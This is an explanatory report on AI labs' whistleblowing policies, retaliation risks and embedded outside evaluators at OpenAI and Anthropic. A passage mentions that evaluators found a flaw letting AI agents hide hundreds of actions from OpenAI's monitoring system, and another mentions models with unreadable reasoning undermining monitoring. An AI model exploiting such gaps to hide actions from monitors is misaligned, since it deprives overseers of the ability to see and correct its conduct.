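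The details in an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it, even without metadata. If only four people have read a log that the report describes, a manager has a short list of suspects. AIWI's collection of anonymous cases includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to search internal messages, e-mails and documents, and had used it to work out which employees had access to leaked information. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI used this tool on Integrity Line reports, but an engineer who knows it exists may still hesitate to include details in one.

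The definition of retaliation is broad. It includes dismissing or demoting someone, isolating them, or cutting their responsibilities because they raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Any policy needs an exclusion like that, because otherwise anyone who complained would be immune from criticism. But a poor performance review is also one of the easiest ways to disguise a punishment.

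OpenAI's policy allows staff to report concerns to regulators, the police, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company first. The list is generous, since it is doubtful whether SB 53 protects a report to a member of Congress, but it does not include journalists or outside researchers. An appendix for the European Union restates the limited circumstances in which EU law protects people who go public, and it is the only part of the policy that covers former employees. In the post announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, and gave national security as a reason.

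The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, improper system access and the use of "non-approved communication channels". OpenAI had therefore put rules about such conduct in writing nine months before it dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026, which supports its claim to have had clear policies. But the policy does not specify which channels are approved, or what a researcher whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator may disclose.

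Employees may find it hard to enforce any of these promises. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates a legal right only if the company explicitly says it does and doesn't disclaim that right in the employment contract, and at-will contracts usually contain a disclaimer. A written policy is still useful to a dismissed employee who does have a legal claim, because a company that ignored its own procedure has to explain why.

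### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety rules

Anthropic has published a much narrower policy, which covers how staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's commitments on managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI, the reporting policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under policies that were not public when AIWI reviewed this one.

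Anthropic wrote its policy on raising concerns for employees and board members, though AIWI thinks research partners and outside evaluators can use it too. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system. An Anthropic employee said in an online discussion that he had looked up the procedure and found a two-page explanation with a link to the reporting site, which he could open from a personal device or after leaving the company. He said he would normally raise a safety concern in an internal channel that all his colleagues could read.

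The policy's usefulness depends on what the RSP commits Anthropic to at the time. An employee can report that the company skipped a test it had promised, but not that the test is worthless or that Anthropic should have promised more. If Anthropic weakens a commitment, employees have fewer breaches they can report. Evan Hubinger's public remark that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would not qualify. OpenAI's definition, which includes gaps in alignment work, suits such a concern better.

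### How outsiders grade the policies

AIWI runs a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It grades how open they are about the policies and the results, not how good the policies are. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the only major company that published its policy in late 2025, so outsiders had nothing comparable to read from Google, Meta or xAI. Google has said it has dedicated ways to raise concerns and strict rules against retaliation, but nobody can check a general assurance like that for exceptions.

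The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The Winter 2025 edition has separate indicators for the transparency and quality of a whistleblowing policy, so a company's result on transparency doesn't depend on how strong its policy is. Anthropic had no public policy at that point, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that the company had described three internal channels on its website and told the institute more in a survey. The institute also asked in the survey why the policy was private. In the answer recorded in Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic gave no reason, but referred to its website and said it expected to share more soon.

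Anthropic published its RSP document afterwards, and OpenAI revised its policy in January. Rocket Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's move could put pressure on other companies to follow. Publication has little downside for a company and a practical benefit, since staff who don't know about an internal channel may go straight to a regulator or a journalist. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' policies.

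The Anthropic employee who looked up the procedure thought that following it mattered much more than publishing it, and he said that Anthropic does follow it. The person he was arguing with replied that a company could publish everything Anthropic had and still run a weak or fake system. Both were right that publishing a policy doesn't show that a company follows it, and neither had any figures on whether Anthropic does.

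### Which figures would show practice

AIWI's campaign also asks companies to publish statistics on how often staff use the internal channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this as of late 2025, according to Transformer. Four figures would be particularly useful, but each could mislead on its own.

A low number of reports is not reassuring by itself, because frightened staff file few complaints. The company should also count safety concerns separately from complaints about expenses and bullying.

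Raising a concern about next week's training run is useless if the answer comes in two months. A lab should therefore report its median time to resolve concerns. It should also report how many reviews ended after the launch or test in question had gone ahead, since the median would not show those cases.

The **share of concerns upheld** works as a measure for misconduct, where an investigator decides whether someone broke a rule. OpenAI's safety reviews don't produce such a verdict, so the company would have to change its procedure to calculate this share for them. It could instead count the reviews after which someone changed a decision.

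OpenAI may check for retaliation up to 45 days after a misconduct case closes, which is too early to catch a missed promotion or a slow exclusion from interesting projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people at a lab raised safety concerns and eight of them had left a year later. If 10% of similar staff leave in an ordinary year, we would expect four departures. Eight or more would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the departures would be worth investigating but would not prove retaliation. People who think their employer is reckless are also more likely to leave by choice. Data on pay, promotions and assignments among those who stayed would help distinguish retaliation from voluntary departures.

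Some of the statistics that campaigners use also lack this kind of comparison. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. AIWI concludes that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. That may be true, but if more than 90% of all whistleblowers tell their employer first, the figure would be the same even if reporting externally were just as risky.

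For now, the public has individual stories. In AIWI's six named cases from AI and big technology companies, people tried internal channels before going outside. Three of the six have founded AI accountability organisations, and one still works for the company he complained about. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, faced surveillance and sanctions, won two legal cases and about £10,000, and remains unemployed. Judging from the list, AIWI appears to have chosen these cases from more than 70 because they were well documented and had some effect. AIWI would never have heard of an employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem.

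### Evaluators inside the building

In autumn 2026 some lab staff gained another possible audience for their concerns. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments without approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

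UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This matters more to a worried engineer than the laptops do, because Anthropic can hardly punish her for talking to METR after encouraging her to do it.

The main exception, however, covers an important subject. According to the Wall Street Journal's investigation, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, Anthropic told staff not to share "model architectures" with METR because such information had a high risk of leaking. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were campaigning about architectures. An Anthropic engineer who feared that the company was building a model with unreadable reasoning could presumably tell METR that monitoring was getting harder, but perhaps could not explain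 why.

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test the system that monitors its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their devices stayed in the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

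METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and that they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. By contrast, when METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging work, it said publicly that the redactions were justified on balance. Under the October agreement, METR can also say when it thinks a redaction by Anthropic is unjustified.

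### May staff talk freely to them?

OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators in November restrict conversations with employees more tightly than Anthropic's do. Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six, can suggest employees to speak to but may speak only to those OpenAI has approved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer whom OpenAI has not approved therefore cannot raise concerns with Apollo confidentially, because OpenAI would learn that she had tried.

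Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, and readers would learn something from a refusal. But it helps least with claims that rest on one person's word, such as an engineer's account of a manager telling her to leave something out of a report.

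Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak called Sam Altman's earlier promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and that nobody had a good answer.

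Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) thezvi considers the assessments worthwhile but notes that none of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Many employee concerns would be about that, so even an approved employee might have a complaint outside the evaluator's scope.

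OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. She said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can ask OpenAI for a statement about things they have learned informally. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that access includes discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Those discussions may be enough to learn how a system operates, but the engineers a company chooses to explain a system are not necessarily the ones who doubt it.

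### The case for limits, and for writing them down

AI companies worry that evaluators who work in their offices could carry secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times. An evaluation organization that visits several labs would be an attractive target for spies even if all its staff were honest. METR discloses two security incidents in 2026 in its list of updates. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. METR has also hired Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators suspected of leaking, which he denies. OpenAI may therefore be particularly wary of unsupervised conversations with METR.

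These are good reasons to restrict some information, but weaker reasons to restrict who may talk, because an employee who is not on OpenAI's list may want to discuss something that isn't secret from the evaluator. Anthropic lets staff talk except about certain subjects, so an engineer there has to decide only whether her subject is excluded. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo excludes most employees, with some exceptions, so an engineer who is not on the list has to ask the company for permission, which a frightened employee is unlikely to do.

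Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But inspectors have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Staff who confide in METR are relying on Anthropic to continue the arrangement and, if it ends, not to hold against them the conversations it encouraged.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. To be useful, the rules would have to say which subjects are excluded, which messaging systems are approved, and how long people must keep their messages. They should also say whether an employee may speak to an evaluator without her manager knowing, and what happens if she reveals too much by mistake. OpenAI's general assurance that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes gives her little guidance. Detailed rules would also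 help the company, because when it dismissed someone who had leaked a secret, it could tell her which rule she had broken.
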